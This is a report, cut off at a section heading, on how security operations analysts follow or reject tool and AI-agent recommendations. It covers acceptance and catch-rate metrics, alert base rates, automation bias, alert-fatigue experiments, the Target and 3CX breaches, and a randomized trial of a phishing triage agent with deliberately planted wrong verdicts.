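# How often security operators follow automated recommendations, and with what error rates

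## How acceptance and error are measured

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts depend heavily on software, since nobody could read the raw logs of a large network. By the time a case reaches an analyst, a tool has usually flagged it as suspicious and often ranked it or proposed a response. A recommendation is any tool output that indicates what the analyst should conclude or do. Some recommendations come from fixed rules and others from AI agents, which are language-model systems that gather evidence and call other tools over several steps.

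Operators sometimes follow wrong recommendations and sometimes reject correct ones. The share of recommendations they accept is the easiest number to collect, but it is almost useless for estimating how often either error occurs.

### From alert to closed ticket

An alert is a message from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Sensors on computers and networks record activity, detection rules compare it with suspicious patterns, and a match produces an alert. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the alerts from all the sensors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can then filter out probable noise, rank the remaining alerts, group those that seem to belong to one attack, and use a language model to help the analyst interpret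 the case.

Junior analysts, known as tier 1, then triage each alert by deciding whether it is a real attack, harmless, or in need of further investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of about fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, describes how analysts, most of them students, did this. They reviewed the alert, gathered evidence from security tools and logs, decided whether the activity was benign or needed escalation, and wrote the result in the ticket. Besides formal procedure, they needed to know which systems the university ran, who used them, and which odd patterns came back every week.

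An analyst who wrongly escalates a ticket wastes somebody's time, and that person will probably notice, but a wrongly closed ticket may never be discovered. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes what each verdict leads to in its instructions to a language model that acts as the final judge of an alert: a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps with no further human review, while a "true positive" verdict sends it to an analyst.

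An operator meets several kinds of recommendation along this path. A verdict is a label such as malicious, uncertain or benign. A priority is a place in the queue. A proposed fix is a change that should remove the problem, and an approval prompt asks a person to allow or deny an action before the software takes it. One product can combine these. According to *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, under one of Microsoft's semi-automatic settings a verdict of "suspicious" creates an action that waits for approval, while "no threats found" creates nothing to approve. Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that analysts can approve pending actions one at a time or select several of the same type, such as quarantining files, and approve them together.

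These differences affect what researchers can count. An analyst who approves forty quarantines with one click has accepted forty recommendations but arguably made one decision. Analysts don't explicitly accept a priority ranking; they follow it by starting at the top, and the alerts at the bottom may go unread. Ndichu and colleagues therefore define a separate uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes any decision.

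### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

For recommendations that an operator can clearly follow or reject, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | A: correct acceptance | B: wrongful rejection |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | C: error accepted | D: error caught |

Three rates come out of the table:

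- Acceptance rate: the share of all recommendations that operators follow, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D).
- Catch rate: the share of wrong or dangerous recommendations that operators reject, D / (C + D).
- Wrongful rejection rate: the share of correct recommendations that operators reject, B / (A + B).

Psychologists and computer scientists usually call cell C over-reliance and cell B under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, eight measured under-reliance, and eight reported an "agreement fraction", which is another name for the acceptance rate. Raees and Papangelis point out that this measure does not show whether people were right to agree.

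If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an operator follows 950, the acceptance rate and the tool's accuracy are both 95%. But the operator may have rejected all, some or none of the wrong recommendations. The table below shows the two extremes and a case between them, in which the operator rejects one recommendation in twenty at random. Its last column assumes a choice between two options, so that rejecting wrong advice produces the right result.

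| Which 50 the operator rejects | Errors caught | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Right results out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the wrong ones | 50 | 100% | 0% | 1,000 |
| A random 50 | 2.5 on average | 5% | 5% | 905 |
| Only right ones | 0 | 0% | 5.3% | 900 |

Without review, the tool would have produced 950 right results. An operator with a 95% acceptance rate can therefore remove all 50 errors, or leave them all in place and add 50 more. The random reviewer also does worse than no reviewer. Schoeffer and colleagues discuss this sort of case in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, where they observe that blindly following more advice can raise expected accuracy without any better ability to tell right from wrong. An intervention that makes people accept more may therefore improve the results even if their review still adds nothing.

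The gap can be even wider with a weaker tool. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) consider a case where an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

When most recommendations are correct, the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well operators catch wrong ones, because it reflects almost entirely how they treat correct ones. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches every wrong one has an acceptance rate only five points lower than an operator who catches none, provided both reject correct recommendations equally often.

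For a tool that proposes actions, the catch rate feeds directly into the damage:

**harmful actions carried out = proposals × share harmful × (1 − catch rate)**

If an agent makes 10,000 proposals, 1% of them are harmful, and operators catch 80% of those, 20 harmful actions go through. If the agent makes 100,000 proposals and nothing else changes, 200 go through, and operators would have to catch 98% to bring the number back to 20. This calculation assumes that the operator is the only safeguard and, more doubtfully, that the catch rate stays the same as the volume grows or as harmful proposals become rarer. It also leaves out the harm from wrongful rejections, such as a repair that never happens, and counts a deleted test file the same as a deleted customer database.

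### Acting on bad advice and missing what the tool missed

Research on automation separates errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst disables an innocent employee's account because a tool labelled it malicious. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag, as when an analyst overlooks an intrusion because no alert appeared. Closing an alert because of a mistaken "benign" verdict counts as commission, even though the result is a missed attack, since the analyst acted on advice.

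The four-cell table holds only cases in which the tool gave advice, so it leaves out omissions, as does the harm formula. Omissions can be a large share of the problem. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared about 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022, with 11 successful attacks described in the centre's own forensic reports. Four of the 11 were undetectable from the network alerts, so an analyst who judged every alert correctly would still have missed them unless another source revealed them.

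Wrong advice can also be either a false alarm or a false reassurance, and reviewers may not check both equally. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models as reviewers. The models judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable, with notes from an analysis program, some of which the experimenters had falsified. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. People may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to report the catch rate for wrong "benign" verdicts separately from that for wrong "malicious" ones.

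### Why most alerts are false

The base rate is the share of cases that are attacks. In security it is so low that even a good detector produces mostly false positives, which are harmless events labeled as attacks.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard worked example. In it, a small computer installation logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand harmless events. It therefore raises about 102 alarms a day, of which two, or about 2%, are real. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, it would have to raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000. Improving a detector's ability to catch intrusions hardly helps, because there are so few to catch.

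This detector raises an alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, which is its false positive rate, but 98% of its alarms are false. The analyst's daily work depends on the second figure, so any error rate reported for a security tool needs to include its denominator.

Measured figures are no more favourable than Axelsson's hypothetical ones. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or one in 10,000, were linked to a successful attack. Not all of the other alerts were mistakes by the tool. At least 27% came from real attempts that failed, and another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched what it should but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. Two studies of the same SOC could report very different error rates depending on whether they count benign triggers as false positives.

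Error rates also depend on whether alerts or incidents are counted. In November 2021, an attacker broke into one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured database, setting off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for login attempts that the compromised server made against other machines. An analyst who dismissed a thousand of these alerts and acted on one would have a very low catch rate per alert but would still have caught the attack.

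Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how frequent false alarms affect the people who read them. He relied instead on research from power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Researchers have since run experiments with security analysts.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. The idea is older than AI agents and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is slack monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but they proposed a single model for both, based on attention.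 They argued that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Analysts with a full queue work under similar conditions.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) applied the concept to SOCs in a review of 48 articles, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They worry that analysts come to rely on automation so much that they stop looking for information that might confirm or contradict it. Their remedies include disclosing both how reliable the tool has been over time and how confident it is in the current recommendation. These are easy to confuse, but a tool with an excellent record can still have low confidence in its recommendation for a particular alert.

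A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of bias, because following a tool is often sensible. If the tool is right 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes twenty minutes, an analyst with hundreds of alerts has to take some verdicts on trust. Even following wrong advice is ambiguous, because the analyst might have made the same mistake unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matched the advice.

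Researchers get around this by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the person initially disagreed with the AI, and counts it separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where first decisions are missing, it uses a control group that worked without AI to estimate that disagreement.

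These numbers are not comparable with acceptance rates from a working SOC. If an analyst already agrees with 90 out of 100 recommendations and changes their mind on four of the other ten, the acceptance rate is 94% over all the recommendations but 40% over the disagreements. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the results are better evidence of how people in general treat advice than of how trained security staff do.

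### When nobody knows the right answer

The catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate both require ground truth, the independently established correct answer for each case. In their formal definitions, Ndichu and colleagues give every alert both a true label and the label the analyst assigned. A working SOC usually has only the analyst's label.

Agreement with the analysts' label is an unreliable measure of the tool's accuracy. If the analysts saw the tool's verdict before deciding, they may have copied it, so even perfect agreement would be compatible with any level of accuracy. Hiding the verdict only partly solves this, because the analyst and the tool often rely on the same logs, and both will miss an attack that leaves no trace in them. Agreement is even less informative when real attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to a real attack, a program that labels every alert benign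 would agree with a flawless analyst 99.99% of the time but detect no attacks.

Later events only partly show whether a decision was correct. Jakubik and colleagues point out that in real decisions, people observe only the outcome of the option they chose. If an analyst blocks a login, nobody finds out what the visitor would have done. If an analyst closes an alert and nothing visible happens, the activity may have been harmless or an intruder may have avoided notice. The forensic reports at the supercomputing centre are about as close to ground truth as one can get in practice, but the investigations behind them took 53 days on average. The reports also cover only the attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so a catch rate calculated from them is probably too high.

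A SOC could instead ask a second analyst, who cannot see the earlier verdicts, to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. This would give a decent estimate of how often analysts reject correct "benign" verdicts, but a much worse estimate of the catch rate. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 would contain no attacks about nine times out of ten. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting wrong advice themselves, but this makes errors far more common in the experiment than they are at work.

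## What analysts do when most alerts are false

Analysts dismiss most alerts and sometimes dismiss real attacks, but it is much less clear that false alerts are the cause. Axelsson worried that people who see mostly false alarms stop responding to them, an effect known as "cry wolf". In many accounts of missed attacks, this effect is the reason nobody acted on an alert. An analyst may also dismiss an alert because there is no time to check it, or because alerts of that kind have nearly always been harmless.

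### How many alerts there are, and how many anyone reads

The best measurements come from the supercomputing centre in Illinois. Yang and colleagues report that the centre's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day from the end of 2020 to mid-2022. A router handled 45% of them automatically, for instance by blocking the address behind an alert. That left about 13,800 a day for a nine-member SOC. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing but triage, they could have spent 19 seconds on each alert. At five minutes per alert, they would have got through 6%.

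Analysts handle familiar alerts in bulk and leave others unopened. The centre's data include which alerts the router handled but not which ones a person read, so the share that nobody examined is unknown.

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out why the alerts had fired. Even with help from two of the SOC's analysts, they could not explain 24% of the alerts from this period, and they acknowledge that some of these may have come from attacks the SOC missed. Many of the harmless alerts came from the organisation's own activities. Outside firms testing the centre's defences set off 2.7 million, and another 2.5 million were notices that logging had failed. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and never documented.

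Other SOCs have far fewer alerts, though most of theirs are false too. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) reports that the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington flagged about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alerts a day, compared with two to four actual incidents. A small team can look at 100 alerts, so the share of false alerts is a separate problem from the number of alerts.

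An often-quoted figure is that 99% of alerts are false. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), this is one lead analyst's estimate, to which the analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, and concluded that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers rather than errors by the tool. For example, one company sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

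Survey respondents' estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, while another estimated that 50 in every 200 were legitimate. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

The interviews also suggest that some analysts escalate too much. Several of the SOCs were companies that monitor other organisations' networks, and an engineer at one said most analysts were afraid not to raise an alert with the customer. If the analyst is held responsible for a missed attack and the customer pays for the extra investigation, a long run of false alerts will not necessarily lead the analyst to dismiss more alerts.

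### How accurate analysts are without AI advice

Whether analysts dismiss too many alerts depends on how often they are right, and few studies have tested this with real alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested twelve full-time analysts on six cases that their own SOC had processed some weeks earlier. Two were real attacks and four were false positives. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six cases and could use their normal tools but not AI, which was not part of the SOC's workflow. For each case, they decided whether the alert was true or false and explained why in their own words.

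The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, but an analyst who called everything a false positive would have scored 67%. They recognised real attacks 19 times out of 24 and false positives 41 times out of 48. Three of the twelve errors were blank answers. In the other nine, analysts dismissed a real attack four times and took a false positive for an attack five times.

The scoring of one case is open to dispute. A machine was contacting an address that Windows uses to check its internet connection, and Moosmann and colleagues counted the alert as a false positive. But in a footnote they say this machine should never have produced such traffic and call the alert a true alarm. If the three analysts who disagreed with the official answer were right, the overall score falls to 75%.

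The analysts' explanations were much worse than their decisions. Only 22 of the 72 answers (31%) combined a correct decision with a correct explanation. In a case about developers' network traffic, eleven analysts correctly called the alert false, but only one could say why. Some answers just repeated the alert's name. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct decisions, though they concede that some analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Relying on intuition is risky even when it is usually right, because analysts will dismiss an attack just as quickly if it imitates a familiar pattern.

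Experienced or confident participants did not always give good explanations. One with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the database of the organisation's machines.

For comparison, Moosmann and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which four analysts each judged ten alerts and got 36 of the 40 decisions right. They took a median of ten minutes per alert, partly because they had to think aloud. Three of the four errors were on alerts that deserved further attention. Unaided accuracy in these two small studies was between 83% and 90%. This is a rough benchmark at best, because true attacks were far more common than they are at work and the analysts knew they were being tested.

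*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what analysts check before they decide. Five junior analysts at a commercial SOC, each with about three months' experience, investigated 200 alerts while thinking aloud. Two analysts worked separately on each alert, for 400 investigations in total. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers replayed the traffic of ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, which produced 22 of the alerts. The other 178 were ordinary alerts.

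The analysts nearly always examined the behaviour of the machine involved. They looked for evidence about the attack itself, such as whether an outside address was malicious, in 89% of investigations of attack alerts and 54% of investigations of harmless alerts. They took a median of eight steps on attack alerts and four on harmless ones. They often stopped as soon as they found one decisive fact. In 24 investigations, they dismissed the alert because the web server had returned a "404" error, meaning the requested page did not exist.

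Some of these shortcuts are efficient, but skipping checks probably reduces accuracy. In earlier work by Kersten and others, following a fixed order of checks raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. An analyst who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right about 91% of the time.

### What happens when more of the alerts are false

None of these studies varied the share of false alerts, so they can't show how false alerts affect judgement. Layman and Roden (2023) did vary it in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, using Cry Wolf, a web application that simulates an intrusion detection system. Their volunteers came from computing mailing lists, a university's IT security office and two security courses, so many were probably closer to trainees than to professional analysts.

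Each participant judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two cities in less time than anyone could travel between them. Some logins came from an attacker, while others had a harmless cause, such as a private network connection that made the user appear to be elsewhere. A playbook explained how to tell them apart. One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 real attacks and 43 false alerts (86% false). Participants didn't know these proportions in advance or learn whether their answers were right.

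| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| False alerts dismissed (calculated from the means) | about 72% | about 77% |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were real attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

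The largest difference is in precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real (fifth row). Layman and Roden treat its fall from 80% to 33% as a decline in performance, and the difference was highly significant (p < 0.001, effect size 0.71 out of a maximum of 1). But precision falls automatically when there are fewer attacks to find. If the first group had judged the second group's alerts as well as its own, it would have escalated about five real attacks and twelve false alerts, for a precision of 31%. The second group escalated more false alerts because it saw more of them, but it dismissed a slightly larger share of the false alerts it saw than the first group did.

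The second group took about 40% longer per alert, averaging 21.4 seconds against 15.6 (effect size 0.56). People who had stopped taking the alerts seriously would presumably have been faster. One participant in this group reported escalating many more alerts than seemed to deserve it, "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The result for missed attacks is inconclusive. On average, the group with more false alerts escalated a smaller share of the real attacks (69% against 78%), but its median was slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Each participant saw only seven real attacks, so one mistake moved their score by 14 percentage points. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

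Roden's thesis appears to describe the same experiment, with 51 participants and the same application, but it gives the higher share of false alerts as 96% and reports that this group caught nearly all the attacks. A 96% share would leave only two real attacks in 50 alerts. The later paper's counts of each alert type give a share of 86%, so its results are safer to use. In both versions, the group with more false alerts was much slower, and neither version shows a significant drop in real attacks caught.

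### Exceptions that outlast the noise

Instead of dismissing a noisy alert every day, a team can add an exclusion to the detection rule so that it no longer fires in that situation. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An exclusion had about an 87% chance of still being in place three years after it was added.

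One of their examples is a rule that detects programs reading the part of Windows memory that holds passwords. After seeing false positives, a maintainer added another Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions with a one-line edit, and the rule has ignored access by that program ever since. This was probably sensible, but the entry gave no date or condition for reconsidering the exception.

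Many exclusions are also easy to abuse. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those that depend on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only one for a particular attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied a shared collection rather than the rules inside working SOCs, so these rates may not hold there. The mechanism should be similar, though, since someone has a reason to add an exception when the noise appears but nobody is responsible for removing it later.

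False alerts can cause missed attacks in this way even when analysts remain just as attentive. Because the analyst never sees the alert, a study of how analysts respond to alerts will not count it.

### Target and 3CX

In 2013, attackers installed malware in the network of the American retailer Target and stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues retell the case from an earlier account. Some months before the attack, Target had bought a malware detection tool from the security company FireEye for $1.6 million. The tool detected the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

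Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the alert. This is a guess, and some details fit it poorly. The tool was only months old, so the team had had little time to learn to distrust its alerts. The analysts in Bangalore, who presumably saw more of the raw alerts, took this one seriously. Target itself said in 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, the team misjudged the alert rather than ignoring it. The account does not show what the team checked, how many other cases were waiting, or how many of the tool's earlier alerts had been false.

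3CX makes telephone software for businesses. Attackers broke into the company and inserted malicious code into its desktop application. In early 2023, customers received the code in official updates that carried 3CX's valid digital signature. From 22 March, security software from SentinelOne flagged the application, and customers asked on 3CX's forum whether this was a false positive. A 3CX employee suggested that they raise it with their security vendor. On 29 March, another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported malicious activity from the application, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

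There was fairly good reason to doubt the alert in this case. When security software suddenly flags an established, correctly signed business application, the security software is usually wrong. The attackers benefited from that expectation. It remains unclear how many customers overrode the alert, whether any of them investigated first, and whether the 3CX employee had dealt with many mistaken detections before. A customer who assumed the alert was false might well have added an exclusion for the application, which would also have silenced later warnings.

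Neither case can show how often dismissing an alert is a mistake. People investigate these decisions because they turned out badly, and nobody writes up the many similar alerts that analysts dismissed correctly.

### Do false alerts cause the dismissals?

If analysts dismiss alerts out of learned distrust, analysts who have seen many false alerts should be less likely than others to respond to the same alert. If they dismiss alerts for lack of time, they should dismiss fewer when they have more time, however many alerts are false. If they are making reasonable use of base rates, they should quickly dismiss kinds of alert that are usually harmless but investigate more closely when the evidence points to an attack.

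Most of the evidence for distrust comes from outside security. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust, so they respond more slowly and less often. In experiments that Layman and Roden review, participants told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of its alarms. The experimenters gave them the figure, so this isn't quite learned distrust. Matching the figure is also a poor strategy, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss three-quarters of the real ones.

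The same experiments suggest that how people respond to unreliable alarms depends largely on whether they can check them. When checking was possible, people who knew the system was unreliable did it more often, which took time. People who had no way to check tended to follow all the alarms or ignore them all. Security analysts can usually check, which may be why participants in the Cry Wolf experiment became slower instead of dismissive.

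An experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), which Layman and Roden also summarise, comes closer to testing the effect of history. One group trained on simulated alerts of which 52% were real attacks, and the other on alerts of which 12% were. Both groups then judged alerts of which 32% were real. The group that had trained on fewer attacks caught fewer in the test, as the cry-wolf idea implies, but also raised more false alarms. Distrust should reduce both numbers by making people more reluctant to call anything an attack. This pattern looks more like a lack of skill in recognising attacks among people who had seen few of them.

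Rarity can also make people worse at spotting threats when no tool has given them false alarms. In Sawyer and Hancock (2018), participants became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. They were judging the emails themselves, so distrust of an alarm is unlikely to explain the result. Layman and Roden note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the messages were harmless. A working SOC is well above that level, while their own experiment went no higher than 86%.

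There is good evidence that staffing and time matter. At the supercomputing centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It discovered the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays, because fewer analysts work on Sundays, not because they trust their tools less then. In the database attack of November 2021, alerts began at 3:44 in the morning and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. Still, more time does not always help. One of the three weakest participants in the study by Moosmann and colleagues was very confident and finished in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed.

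Analysts also seem to use base rates fairly sensibly. The junior analysts whom Kersten and colleagues observed did more work on the alerts that came from attacks, although nobody had told them which ones did. At the supercomputing centre, the SOC used the network monitor to discover all seven of the known attacks that set off relevant network alerts. One of them, an employee or user mining cryptocurrency on an internal account, produced a single alert on a day with about 25,000. The SOC had written the rule behind that alert after the monitor missed an earlier mining attack. An attack that everybody dismissed would not appear among the known ones, so the SOC may have missed others. But the record does show that a SOC can find real attacks among thousands of irrelevant alerts.

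Analysts can't realistically check every alert carefully. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack and each takes ten minutes to check, an analyst would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to find a real attack. Analysts therefore have to dismiss some alerts on little evidence, and this can be the right policy even though it sometimes lets an attack through.

The weak point is that analysts take base rates from memory more often than from records. In 400 investigations, Kersten and colleagues saw an analyst search the system for how often an alert had fired before only once. In 87, analysts relied on what they remembered about earlier or related alerts, typically that this sort of thing happened all the time. Memory is quick and often accurate, but these analysts had been in the job for only three months. A remembered rate is also a poor guide to an alert that differs from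 the usual ones. An alert that a colleague has already escalated, as at Target, is more likely to be real than one straight from the tool, and an analyst who applies the same expectation to both will dismiss too many of the escalated ones.

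## A trial of 167 analysts with an AI phishing triage agent

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and each report becomes an alert for the SOC. According to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), more than 90% of these reports are false positives in most organisations. The post introduced Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, an AI agent that examines each reported email, including its links and attachments, and gives a verdict with a short explanation.

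*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI phishing triage agent with 167 professional security analysts. Bono, who works for Microsoft, included deliberately wrong verdicts, so the trial can measure how often analysts agree with the agent and how often they catch its errors.

### How the trial worked

Bono began with 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported. To establish the ground truth, expert graders and security researchers examined the emails in depth and found 11 malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst then classified 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious, one at a time, and could not change an earlier answer. For each email, they could open a folder of evidence, such as screenshots, the raw text, a list of links, and attachments that Microsoft had made safe.

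Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- Control (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for every email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- Blind (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created errors for the analysts to catch. To create a wrong "benign" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached the explanation for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono checked that nothing in the borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the email. Bono produced a pool of ten wrong "benign" verdicts and five wrong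 "malicious" ones.

Every queue held one harmless email that the agent had judged malicious and one malicious email it had judged benign, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. Four of the five "malicious" verdicts in a queue were right (80%), as were 19 of the 20 "benign" verdicts (95%). Bono told the Aware group to expect roughly these percentages. The agent's perfect score on the 93 emails was probably luck. Microsoft had measured a catch rate close to 80% internally on larger samples, and at 80% the agent would catch all 11 attacks about one time in twelve.

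### How analysts treated right and wrong verdicts

The control column below shows how many analysts gave the same answer as the agent without seeing its verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| "Benign", correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
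| "Benign", wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The largest difference is in the last row. When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, 46% of the Aware group missed the attack, compared with 17% of the controls. Each analyst saw one such email, so these rates correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52.

Correct "benign" verdicts helped, though. The controls called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the Aware group, a difference of four false alarms in a queue of 25 emails.

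The Aware group caught 54% of wrong "benign" verdicts and 46% of wrong "malicious" ones, so the table does not show that analysts are worse at catching wrong "benign" verdicts. The two kinds of advice differed in how far they moved analysts from what they would have done unaided. The controls recognised most attacks but struggled with the harmless emails that Bono had chosen for the false alarms.

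The asymmetry is also less certain than the p-values suggest. The rough 95% interval for the increase in errors caused by a wrong "benign" verdict is 12 to 46 percentage points. For a wrong "malicious" verdict, the interval runs from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The difference between the two effects is 23 points, with an interval of about −2 to 48. The trial is therefore good evidence that wrong "benign" verdicts mislead analysts, but it doesn't rule out that wrong "malicious" verdicts mislead them too, perhaps by nearly as much.

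### Why a "benign" verdict might carry more weight

One possible reason is that Bono told the analysts that "benign" verdicts were right more often (95% against 80%), so it would be sensible to rely on them more.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, provide a way to measure this. They distinguish acting on an alarm, which they call compliance, from relaxing after an all-clear, which they call reliance. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often the alarms are right, and reliance only on how often the all-clears are right. They measure both by how far a cue shifts a person's threshold for reporting a threat:

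**threshold = −½ × [z(share of threats reported) + z(share of harmless cases reported)]**

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and a higher threshold means that a person needs stronger evidence to call an email malicious. With Bono's percentages, a "benign" verdict raised the analysts' threshold by about 0.8, while a "malicious" verdict lowered it by only about 0.2. The analysts' ability to tell attacks from harmless emails hardly changed. A "benign" verdict mostly made them more reluctant to call anything malicious, which would explain why they raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks.

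In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). When only 75% of the red cues were right, the students ignored the green cues, even though 90% of those were right. Bono's analysts, by contrast, relied heavily on "benign" verdicts despite being told that one in five "malicious" verdicts was wrong. The students learned how reliable the cues were from feedback after every answer, whereas the analysts were given two percentages and no feedback. This may be why the analysts were better at judging the two kinds of verdict separately.

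The agent's explanations may matter as well. In one of the trial's examples, the agent called an email malicious because it contained a fake DocuSign notification with a link to a suspicious domain. An analyst can check this by looking at the link. The example of a "benign" explanation mostly lists things the agent looked for and did not find, so an analyst would have to repeat the whole search to check it. Similarly, the language models in Liu and Gao's experiment could check a false alarm but tended to accept a false assurance.

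The order of the emails could also have contributed. In the Aware group, the wrong "benign" verdict always came between the sixth and twenty-fifth email, after a run of mostly malicious ones. The Control group could see the same email at any point. Analysts who had already found four attacks may have expected fewer in the rest of the queue, or may have been getting tired. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its answers could show whether the order mattered. Bono planned to compare all three groups on the agent's right and wrong verdicts but published these results only for the Aware and Control groups.

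### The resolve-benign protocol and the headline gains

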